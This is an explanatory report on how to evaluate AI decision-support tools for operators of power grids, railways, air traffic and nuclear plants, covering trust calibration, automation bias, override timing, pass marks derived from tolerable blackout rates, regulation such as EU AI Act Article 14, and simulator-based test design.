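# Evaluating AI decision support for critical infrastructure operators: metrics for trust, transparency and override

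## Operators, AI recommendations and the meaning of trust

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, such as an action, a ranking, a diagnosis or a warning, and leaves the decision to that person. In critical infrastructure, that person is an operator who is trained and authorized to run a power grid, railway, airspace, nuclear plant or water system. Operators stay responsible for the outcome whether or not they follow the software, so an evaluation has to cover the operator and the AI together. It has to test whether operators understand the recommendations, whether they act on the right ones, and whether they can override (reject, change, stop or reverse) the wrong ones in time to prevent damage.

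### A switching decision on a power grid

Grid operators try to run the network so that it survives the loss of any single line, transformer or power station. Suppose a simulation at 13:30 shows that the network will breach this rule from 16:00, when the wind picks up, because losing line A would then push line B to 118% of the current it can safely carry. An AI assistant proposes changing the connections inside a substation so that part of the power takes another route, and it predicts that line B would then reach only 92%.

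Without an assistant, the operator would have to find such an action alone. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this work at the French grid company RTE, where operators explored solutions mostly by hand, guided by experience, and checked them in a simulator. With an assistant, the operator starts with a candidate action and has to judge whether it relieves line B without overloading another line, whether it will still help at 18:00, and whether the breakers can operate now or need to cool down after an earlier switching. The operator may also know about a storm, a repair crew or a neighbouring control centre's plans that are not in the AI's data.

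Operators have limited time to judge a recommendation. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the deadline is 16:00 and the switching takes ten minutes, the last time to decide on it is 15:50. But an operator who rejects the advice needs an alternative, which may be a power station that takes two hours to start and so must be decided on by 14:00. The operator therefore has 30 minutes, rather than two hours and 20 minutes, to discover that the advice is wrong while the better alternative is still open. If line A fails before anyone has acted, line B heats up and expands until protective equipment disconnects it. If that takes 15 minutes, the operator has only five minutes to decide on the switching.

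A wrong acceptance could move the overload to another line or leave the grid less able to withstand another failure. At worst, it could lead to a large-scale blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that congestion on a line can set off cascading failures that end in one. A wrong rejection usually does less harm. The operator pays for a power station that the grid did not need, or cuts some customers' consumption. But if no alternative works in time, it can also lead to a large-scale blackout.

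On most days neither error has visible consequences. Line A stays in service all afternoon, so a harmful switching action looks the same as a good one. Operators therefore get little feedback on whether they were right to accept or reject a recommendation, and an evaluator cannot learn much by counting blackouts.

### AI tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call infrastructures critical because vital functions of society, including safety, health and economic stability, depend on them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note that a failed AI model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility may stop the power or the water. They argue that adoption in the United States is outpacing the ability to guard against such failures, and they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as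 AI replaces human labour.

In air traffic, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a tool called SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026, and on November 10 announced an extension to all 22 en route traffic centers. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is meant to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and flight paths before aircraft depart. The people involved therefore often have far longer to decide than the grid operator above. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how recommendations reach individual facilities. The software combines about 200 streams of data. FAA specialists in Washington analyze the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center, which forwards them to the facilities. Managers there decide whether to implement them, and controllers remain responsible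 for keeping aircraft apart. An evaluator would first have to decide whose trust to measure, since at least three groups handle each recommendation.

The FAA credits SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights, each of which took about 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel on average. These figures don't show how many recommendations local managers declined, or whether they declined the right ones. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation period. The announcement of the nationwide rollout came 50 days after the launch and, as Ryan notes, did not address the members' questions about testing and training.

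Power grid operators have been slower to adopt AI decision support. In 2025 Leyli-abadi and colleagues described its use in transmission control rooms as still in its infancy, with GridOptions, a congestion tool at the Dutch-German operator TenneT, among the first deployments. Much of the recent activity supports work outside the control room. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review new power plants' applications to connect. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out autonomous operation of PJM's grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

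Several grid projects build on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot at the California grid operator for handling requests to take equipment out of service. The assistant is meant to flag anomalies in a request, identify the transmission paths it affects and recommend next steps. Its suggestions are advisory, and it cites the past requests and operating procedures it retrieves so that the operator can check a suggestion against its source. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, presents a more ambitious design. Its eGridGPT combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid to advise control room operators. One intended use is handling a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can examine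 each alarm at that rate, so an operator who uses such an assistant has to rely on its selection to some degree.

Nuclear plants began by using AI to search documents. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that the tool at California's Diablo Canyon plant only helped workers find their way through technical documents. Its maker, Atomic Canyon, has since offered an assistant to the whole US fleet, after a six-month pilot that included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the assistant uses regulations and industry guidance to answer questions, and finds comparable events at other plants. A troubleshooting assistant is in development. This would be a larger step than it may appear, because it would presumably suggest what is wrong with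 the equipment, whereas a search tool only returns records.

Railways have long used traffic management software with some automation. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors trains in real time and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has worked on an automatic dispatching assistant. Dispatchers may have minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a lesser obstruction.

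Records across these sectors may not be good enough to support an evaluation. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's judgment that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without such a record, a utility reviewing a bad decision will struggle to tell whether the advice was wrong or the operator misread it.

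### Three arrangements of human and AI

The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It distinguishes three ways to divide the work.

Under *AI-assisted full human control*, as in GridOptions, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action. In the switching case, the assistant would show the overload and one or more remedies but would change nothing on the grid itself.

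Under *joint human-AI decision-making*, the operator and the AI can both observe, decide and act, and each needs to know what the other is doing. They can also learn from each other. To allow this, the framework suggests keeping some actions as specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify. An operator might change the proposed switching to spare an ageing breaker, and the AI could take that preference into account next time.

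Under *full AI-based control*, the AI performs whole functions on its own, and the operator combines and supervises them. In a railway example from Mussi and colleagues, the system detects a disruption, chooses a new schedule and implements it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the priority of certain trains. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that operators be able to fall back to lower levels of automation if something goes wrong, down to the finest manual control.

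Mussi and colleagues think that no single division of work between operators and AI suits every task, and they want operators to adopt more autonomous arrangements only after a tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. Measures of trust, transparency and override make sense wherever a person makes the decision or can still intervene, including under supervised autonomy if the supervisor has enough time and information to do so. They don't apply to a relay that disconnects an overheated line, because no operator accepts or rejects its action. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far people can oversee the more automated systems in practice.

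### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. *Reliance* is the operator's behaviour in response to the advice. Evaluators usually measure trust by asking operators about it and reliance by observing their decisions.

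Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur alone. An operator may trust the AI without relying on it, firmly believing that it has found the best switching action but declining it because a repair crew is working in the substation. Another operator, who has doubted the tool for months, may rely on it without trusting it, accepting its proposal because a line has just failed, five minutes remain to act and no other plan is ready. The first operator would rank higher than the second on a trust questionnaire but lower in a log of accepted recommendations.

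*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. Mussi and colleagues use the word for a broad set of qualities, including safety, robustness, transparency and fairness. Some philosophers object that software has no motives or moral obligations and so cannot deserve trust as a person can. Leyli-abadi and colleagues avoid this objection by treating trustworthiness as compliance with specific requirements. This definition is also more useful for testing.

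Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter a good deal in control rooms. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. For example, an AI might give 1,000 recommendations in calm weather, 98% of them correct, and 200 in storms, 80% of them correct, for an overall accuracy of 95%. An operator who always expects 95% accuracy is right on average but badly prepared for a storm, because trust has to change with the situation to be useful.

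Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015), in a review of research on trust in automation, sorted the sources of trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill. *Learned trust* comes from what a person has heard about a system before using it and from their experience with it.

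Airline dispatchers offer an example of learned trust. Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, a route adviser from the company that now builds SMART, since 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) quotes an Alaska manager who recalls that the dispatchers were skeptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results. This is a manager's recollection of how dispatchers responded to good results, and it does not show whether they also learned when to doubt the tool, which calibration depends on.

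### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

*Humans and Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, 1997) supplied the standard terms for problems in how people use automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, so some failures that operators encounter originate in design or management decisions.

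Misuse and disuse describe patterns of use. *Over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice) describe single decisions, so they are easier to count. Neither proves that the operator was careless, since someone may check a recommendation thoroughly against the available information and still accept an error. Some authors blur the line between trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Mussi and colleagues, for example, define overtrust as human reliance that exceeds the AI's reliability. Their example is an operator in a grid emergency who leaves a congested line alone because the AI's recommendations seem sufficient. An evaluator would want to know whether that operator trusted the AI or had no time to look, since better information might help in the first case and more time in the second.

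*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, can lead to over-reliance. The operator may act on wrong advice despite contrary readings on the screen, or miss a problem because no alert appeared. Marot and colleagues give a psychological reason to expect this bias. In familiar situations, people's slow, deliberate reasoning mostly accepts whatever their fast intuition proposes, and an AI recommendation could replace that intuition. They also worried that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to depend on the system until they lose their own knowledge of the grid, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails.

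### Transparency and explanation

*Transparency*, the usual proposal for keeping trust calibrated, is how far a system lets the operator see what the AI is doing and why, its level of confidence, and what it predicts will happen next. An *explanation* is narrower and gives the reasons for a particular output. Mussi and colleagues add a difference in timing, in that an explanation justifies what the system has already done, while transparency shows the current state of the process. For the switching action, an explanation might be that the new connections send part of line B's load over line C. A transparent display would also show which wind forecast the AI used, how uncertain the 92% figure is, and how the loading changes as new measurements arrive.

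Operators need explanations of AI recommendations. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the page of an early-stage open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET, lists opaque recommendations among the barriers to using AI in control rooms, because operators find them hard to evaluate. But an explanation alone does not solve the problem. Mussi and colleagues warn that operators often have to trust simple explanations blindly too, and they would prefer tools that operators can explore, for example to investigate what the AI can and cannot do. A fluent explanation might even increase operators' trust in a wrong recommendation.

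### Why the accuracy of the AI is not enough

Developers commonly report how often a model is right. The AI in the earlier example is right in 95% of 1,200 cases. Of its 60 wrong recommendations, 20 come in calm weather and 40 in storms. Three imaginary operators receive the same recommendations. All three accept every recommendation in calm weather, and they differ only in what they do during storms.

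| What the operator does in storms | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 0 |
| Checks each recommendation, catching 36 of the 40 errors but also rejecting 8 right ones | 24 | 8 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 160 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row. Which row is best depends on how much harm accepted errors and needless rejections each cause. The operator who rejects everything in storms accepts four fewer errors than the one who checks, but makes 152 more needless rejections. A more accurate model does not guarantee fewer accepted errors. If the developer halved the errors, so that the AI was right 97.5% of the time, an operator who accepted everything would accept 30 wrong recommendations, still more than the 24 that the careful operator accepted with the weaker model.

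Higher accuracy also gives operators less practice in rejecting wrong recommendations. An operator who receives four recommendations a shift will see a wrong one about every five shifts at 95% accuracy and about every ten at 97.5%. Testing the model alone on stored cases can estimate how often the wrong switching action will come up, but not whether the operator will recognize it by 14:00, while there is still time to start the power station.

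## Deciding what the evaluation must show

The evaluator's first step is to state claims about what operators know and do, each specific enough that a test could prove it false. Evaluations of AI assistants often start instead from a goal such as "operators should trust the tool", which is a poor thing to test. The operator who accepted all 60 wrong recommendations in the earlier example might give the AI the highest score on a trust questionnaire, and a developer could report that as a success.

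### Four claims that a test can refute

The evaluation must show whether operators can tell what the AI is doing, whether they reject wrong advice and use correct advice, and whether they can override the AI before harm occurs. The table shows one way to test each of these for the assistant that recommends switching actions. A *planted error* is wrong advice that the evaluators put into a test scenario. An *initial decision* is the operator's own answer, recorded before the AI's advice appears. The percentages are illustrative, and a later example derives some of them.

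| Claim | Metric | Data needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can tell what the AI is doing | Share of correct answers about the AI's aim, inputs and next step | Questions during pauses in a simulated shift, and a log of what the AI was doing | Operators answer fewer than 80% of the questions correctly |
| Operators reject wrong advice | Share of dangerous planted errors that operators accept | Scenarios with planted errors, and a log of each decision | Operators accept more than 10% |
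| Operators use right advice | Share of right recommendations that operators reject, and the change from initial to final decisions | Scenarios with right advice, and initial and final decisions | Operators reject more than 5%, or their final decisions are no better than their initial ones |
| Operators can override the AI before harm occurs | Share of accepted dangerous errors that operators reverse in time | Times at which the error starts, the operator responds, the reversal takes effect and damage would begin | Operators reverse fewer than half in time |

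Each claim needs its own test because an operator can satisfy one and fail another. An operator who rejects all advice will reject every planted error, so only scenarios with correct advice will reveal the problem. Another may notice a bad switching action within seconds of approving it but be unable to reverse it until the breakers have cooled down.

The claim about understanding differs from the other three because operators' decisions are ultimately what matters in a control room. But if operators reject faulty recommendations for the wrong reasons, their results may not carry over to situations the test left out. An operator who rejected a planted error because it involved an unfamiliar substation could easily accept the next error at a familiar one.

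Before the test, the evaluators also have to define "wrong" advice. Suppose the AI proposes an action that would bring line B down to 97% of its limit, and the operator knows one that would bring it down to 92%. The advice is safe but second-best, and an operator who rejects it has not made a mistake. It makes sense to count dangerous advice separately from inferior advice, and to have experts classify every case using a simulator before any operator sees it. Cases on which the experts disagree should not count toward a pass or a fail.

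Project teams also need to set the pass mark, or *acceptance criterion*, in advance. If operators accept three of 20 planted errors, a team without a pass mark can call the 85% rejection rate encouraging, while a team that had set a 10% limit on accepted errors would have to report a failure.

### How the AI's role and the hazard change the test

The table assumes that the AI makes a single recommendation. Other designs call for different measures.

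Some assistants only supply information, such as a summary of alarms. They make no recommendations, so evaluators cannot use a log of accepted recommendations to measure how the assistant's errors affect operators. For these assistants, the equivalent of wrong advice is a false statement or an omission. To test the effect of an omission, evaluators could remove an important alarm from the summary and measure how often operators still find the problem and how long they take.

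An operator given ranked options can make a bad choice without simply agreeing with the AI. GridOptions, the congestion tool at TenneT, offers several plans with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this draws on operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. An evaluator could test this argument by giving comparable operators the same cases with either a single recommendation or a list. Some lists should put a dangerous plan first, to show whether operators simply take the top one. Others should contain no good plan, because operators also need to recognize when to look beyond the list.

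Under the most automated of these designs, the AI acts unless the operator vetoes it, so doing nothing has the same effect as accepting. If the AI announces a switching action at 14:00 and carries it out at 14:05, an operator who spends four minutes on another alarm has one minute left to judge it. The decisive measure is the share of dangerous actions that operators stop in time while busy with other work. Testing operators who have nothing else to do would make the design look safer than it is.

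The same software can fill more than one of these roles. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed air traffic system that predicts when supervisors should split or merge sectors of airspace, and either recommends a plan or implements it automatically. Evidence from using it to recommend plans would not justify letting it implement them, because supervisors who reliably reject a bad plan when asked may not notice one that is already under way.

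The hazard determines which errors matter most. When a railway assistant reroutes trains around a minor obstruction and a separate signalling system keeps them apart, a bad recommendation mainly causes delay. The operator can often correct it later, and rejecting good advice may cause about as much delay as accepting bad advice. For the switching assistant, a wrong acceptance could contribute to a blackout, so the limit on wrong acceptances should be much stricter than the limit on needless rejections. When an action cannot be reversed, evaluators cannot count on later overrides, and operators have to catch the error before they approve the action.

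### Deriving a pass mark from a tolerable rate of harm

The 10% limit in the table can come from a calculation. The numbers below are invented, but a control room could replace them with its own.

A harmful switching action is one in which an operator accepts dangerous advice from the AI and does not reverse the action in time. Suppose the control room decides it can tolerate the AI contributing to one large blackout per century, and engineers estimate from simulations that one in 50 harmful actions would lead to such a blackout. The tolerable rate of harmful actions is then 50 per century, or 0.5 a year.

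Now suppose that the AI gives the 1,200 recommendations from the earlier example in one year. Sixty of them are wrong, but 50 of these would only waste money, and the other ten would endanger the grid. The expected number of harmful actions per year is:

*H = D × a × (1 − r)*

*D* is the number of dangerous recommendations per year, *a* is the share of them that operators accept, and *r* is the share of those accepted that operators reverse in time. *H* is the maximum number per year that operators may accept and fail to reverse in time. With *D* = 10 and *H* = 0.5, *a* × (1 − *r*) can be at most 0.05. Operators may therefore accept at most 10% of dangerous recommendations if they reverse half of those accepted in time, and at most 5% if they can't reverse any.

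The careful operator from the earlier example, who caught 90% of the errors in storms but accepted everything in calm weather, would fail. If eight of the ten dangerous recommendations come in storms and two in calm weather, the operator accepts an average of 0.8 in storms and both in calm weather, or 2.8 in total. If half of those are reversed, 1.4 harmful actions a year remain, nearly three times the limit. Even a perfect record in storms would leave one a year, twice the limit. Evaluators who planted errors only in storm scenarios, where the AI is weakest, would miss this failure.

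The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If one in ten harmful actions would lead to a blackout, instead of one in 50, the control room could tolerate only 0.1 harmful actions a year, and operators could accept only 2% of the dangerous advice. Operators may not be able to achieve that, however good their training. The developer could instead add an automatic check that simulates every recommendation and blocks those that would overload a line. If the check removed eight of the ten dangerous recommendations, the limit for operators would return to 10%, provided that they caught the remaining two as often as the others. They might not, because errors that get past a simulator are probably harder for people to see too.

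Evaluators should also measure *r* only on errors that operators have accepted. People who missed a problem when they approved an action may be slow to notice it afterwards, so if evaluators tell operators to reverse an action, they will overestimate how often operators would do so unprompted. Evaluators also need to redo the calculation when the AI changes. If a new version gives twice as much advice with the same error rate, *D* doubles and the permitted share of accepted errors halves. All of these limits apply to the true rate of acceptance, not just the observed one, so a test needs enough planted errors to show that the true rate is below the limit.

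The evaluation needs a separate pass mark for using correct advice, because an operator who rejects everything would meet the one for wrong advice. The AI gives 1,140 correct recommendations a year, so a 5% limit on rejecting them would allow 57 rejections. At €20,000 each, these would cost €1.14 million a year, which the control room can compare with what the AI saves. The operator who rejected everything in storms would fail because they turned down 160 correct recommendations, or 14%.

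If the people running a control room cannot agree on a tolerable blackout rate, they could use its present performance as the baseline. Operators would work through the same scenarios with and without the AI, and the AI would pass if they took no more harmful actions with it than without it. This avoids the uncertain estimates but accepts the control room's current level of risk.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

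The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. *Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers human oversight of high-risk AI. It requires providers (the companies that develop or supply a system) to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

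These abilities correspond closely to three of the four claims. The exception is the use of right advice, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks, not to make a tool useful. The article also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which matches the reasoning about roles and hazards above. But it contains no metric, test method or pass mark. For example, it requires that people be able to override an output but doesn't state how quickly or how often they must succeed. A provider could present a working stop button as evidence, and an evaluator would still not know whether operators press it in time.

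The provision on automation bias is even harder to test. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. An operator can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation, so awareness scores could be excellent without any drop in accepted errors. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also criticizes the law's focus on providers, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the utility determines much of that context, including how many operators are on shift and what else they have to do, so a provider's laboratory results may not hold there.

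Article 14 covers only some control-room tools. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The category does not name railways or air traffic, which have their own EU safety legislation. *Recital 55* of the Act explains that safety components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. A tool that warns of overloads and proposes remedies may well qualify, but an assistant that searches maintenance records probably would not.

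According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the start of these duties for AI in critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Neither change altered what Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do.

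European standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. In September 2026 the German standards body, DIN, published a draft of Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers human oversight. The draft gives requirements and guidance mainly for organizations that put AI on the market or into service, in any sector. Such a general standard can require a provider to test whether people can override a system, but it is unlikely to specify that a grid operator must be able to do so by 15:50. The utility or its regulator would still have to set that limit. Part 1, on logging, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Evaluators can calculate how often operators accept wrong advice only if the system logs both the advice and the response.

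### Guidance from NIST and sector regulators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a voluntary guide for critical infrastructure. In its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 7, 2026), NIST promises "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" and support for rigorous testing. The note sets out aims and a call for contributions. On the accompanying web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, NIST invites people from all sectors to join a group that will comment on the work.

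Most of the examples in the note describe desirable features of the AI. One is a diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations, and another is an optimization system that copes gradually with bad conditions while alerting its human supervisors. The note proposes no measures of how operators respond. To make the second example testable, an evaluator would have to add, for instance, that supervisors notice the alert within two minutes and take over successfully in 95% of cases.

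Aviation guidance deals with human factors in more depth. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person by supplying information or supporting a decision, and Level 2 covers AI that works with a person as part of a team. The level determines which objectives on explanations, situation awareness and the division of tasks a company must meet to get approval. The objectives specify what the company should demonstrate, but the company mostly chooses the numbers itself. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal to develop its approach to trustworthy AI into detailed specifications.

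Nuclear regulators have the most experience testing people and control rooms together, although their main guidance predates current AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) calls for trained crews to work through realistic scenarios on a simulator before a new control room design is approved. It separates pass/fail measures from measures that help explain the results. Evaluators could test an AI assistant the same way, but they would have to plant persuasive wrong advice, which a conventional control room test doesn't necessarily include.

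Mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, including PER-003 and PER-005, require utilities to employ certified grid operators and train them systematically. These standards do not limit how often a certified operator may accept a wrong recommendation from an AI.

Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, written for the Europe's Rail research program, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) strongly recommend using *human readiness levels* alongside them, to keep the evidence about people from falling behind the technology. The report deals with trains that software drives under a driver's supervision. In a Dutch simulation with several kinds of staff, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automated trains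 did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures. A technical test of the train alone would not have revealed this.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a US standard for human readiness levels in 2021. Its nine levels run from basic research on human performance, through trials with prototypes and simulators, to successful use in operation with continued monitoring. An AI assistant that has run on live grid data for a year might rank high on the technology readiness scale even though operators have only commented on a prototype. Comparing its technology and human readiness levels would reveal this gap before the control room depends on the tool. The human readiness level indicates which evidence should exist at each stage, but not whether operators performed well enough, so the evaluation also needs pass marks for their performance.

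### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

The AI4REALNET project goes further than most official guidance in specifying what to measure. Its evaluation protocol, report D4.1, contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. CORDIS's list of the project's results, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, gives the protocol three purposes: to assess technical performance and scalability, to assess robustness and safety, and to find the best balance between AI and human in each use case. The results will come from two validation campaigns, according to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*.

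Some of the indicators concern the AI alone, such as how well it recovers from cyberattacks and equipment failures simulated by software agents. The human-centred indicators cover operators' trust and workload, the usability of the tool, and how well people and AI work together. Others concern the operator's autonomy, long-term effects on people, and *co-learning*, in which operator and AI learn from each other.

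Operators take part through InteractiveAI, a shared interface for the three sectors. It combines a live view of the network with a timeline of events, risk warnings and suggestions that the operator can adopt, according to the project's presentation to LF Energy. AI4REALNET has also developed software, published in its code repository, that estimates operators' stress and cognitive performance from physiological data. Evaluators could use these estimates to tell whether an operator was under strain when accepting a bad recommendation, but they would still need to know the right answer in each scenario to judge whether the recommendation was bad.

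### A broad set of indicators or a few decisive ones

A broad set of measures can reveal harms that a single measure would miss. An assistant can reduce errors this year while operators slowly lose the skill to manage without it, and an evaluation that counted only accepted errors would not detect the decline. A broad set also helps to explain failures. If operators accept too many planted errors, the remedy depends on whether they misunderstood the AI, had too much to do or were afraid to contradict it. People are also less likely to tailor the tool or the training to the test when evaluators measure many things.

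But the evaluation cannot require an assistant to pass all 62 indicators. Suppose a good assistant had a 5% chance of missing each pass mark through bad luck. If the results were independent, its chance of passing all 62 would be 0.95 to the power of 62, or about 4%, so nearly every good assistant would fail.

Averaging the indicators can hide a failure that good usability cannot make up for. An assistant could score 90 out of 100 on nine indicators and 20 on the tenth, the share of dangerous errors that operators reject, and still average 83.

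The nuclear approach of separating decisive measures from explanatory ones avoids both problems. For the switching assistant, three measures could decide the outcome: the share of dangerous errors that operators accept, the share of those accepted errors that they reverse in time, and the share of right advice that they reject. Before the test, the control room would set pass marks for these measures in calm weather and in storms. Understanding, reported trust and workload would help explain the results. An explanatory measure could become decisive if the job demands it. For example, an operator who has to justify each switching action to a neighbouring control centre needs to understand the AI's reasons well enough to give them, and a control room could reasonably refuse a tool that left its operators unable to do so.

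## Designing the test

Once evaluators have settled their claims and pass marks, they need a test that operators could fail. The most developed method is the nuclear industry's *integrated system validation*, which tests trained crews in a simulator. O'Hara and Fleger (2019) call it the industry's primary means of validating the human factors of new and modified plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its expectations in NUREG-0711, the review model mentioned earlier. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refers to NUREG-0711 for detailed review procedures. Much of NUREG-0711's advice would apply just as well to a grid control room that adds an AI assistant.

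### Setting

In a *desk study*, operators read cases or look at screenshots and decide whether they would accept the AI's recommendation. Each operator can judge dozens of cases in a day, so this is a quick way to find confusing displays and discard planted errors that are too obvious. But operators in a desk study have no other tasks to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. A desk study will therefore probably underestimate how often operators accept wrong advice on a busy shift.

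A *part-task simulator* reproduces one part of the job, such as managing congestion, and responds to what the operator does. Evaluators can time each decision and run many trials under the same conditions. They can also let a harmful action take effect and see whether the operator reverses it. But they have to add the demands of the rest of the job, for example with alarms and phone calls, or operators will again have too much attention to spare.

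A *full control room simulator* reproduces the whole workplace. The NRC wants it to include displays and procedures that a scenario does not require, because neighbouring controls may affect how people use the ones they need. It also wants data to arrive with the same delays as in the plant. This is especially important for testing AI advice, because outdated advice will be easier to spot if measurements reach the operator faster in the simulator than on shift. However, a full simulator takes whole crews off the roster, and a session may produce only a few decisions about the AI's advice.

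Grid operators are gaining access to better simulators. Dognini's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition* describes plans to add AI testing to a research control room at TU Delft in the Netherlands. The university will work with TenneT to test algorithms under difficult conditions on digital copies of the grid, without endangering the live network. In *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility for the European energy sector*, Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier test facilities check electrical equipment and communications, and lack the tools to test AI services. They demonstrate their own facility on hydropower forecasting, local grid coordination and the control of municipal buildings. Evaluators could draw realistic cases from such a facility, but they would still have to recruit operators and record their decisions.

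In a *silent trial*, the AI runs on live data while the operators on duty work without seeing its advice. The trial shows how often the AI is wrong in practice, including in unusual network states missing from simulations. It cannot measure reliance, because nobody responds to the advice. An off-duty colleague could judge the recommendations in parallel, but would not be responsible for the outcome. Evaluators also have to simulate the effects of each recommendation, since nobody carried it out.

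No single setting provides both realism and large numbers of trials, so it makes sense to use several. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) recommends this for control rooms. Evaluators begin with concepts and parts of the system, then test the whole, with stricter controls where more depends on the result. The agency's task group originally wanted to combine data from different stages, but outside experts doubted that this was technically sound, and the group decided to combine each stage's conclusions instead. By the same reasoning, 200 correct rejections in a desk study can't make up for a shortage of simulator trials. If the developer retrains the AI between stages, evaluators also have to repeat earlier tests unless they can show that the change does not affect the results.

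### Participants

Most studies of reliance have used lay participants, but the NRC wants validation tests to use licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. The sample should vary in experience, age and other characteristics that could affect performance. It should exclude members of the design team, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews known to be especially good. O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, also warn against using only volunteers, which is a particular risk with AI because operators who volunteer to try a new assistant may well already like it.

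Evaluators cannot assume that experience protects operators from over-reliance. The 2010 review found complacency among both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. But experts may notice a bad switching action that a layperson could not recognize, so results from lay participants could overstate or understate operators' over-reliance.

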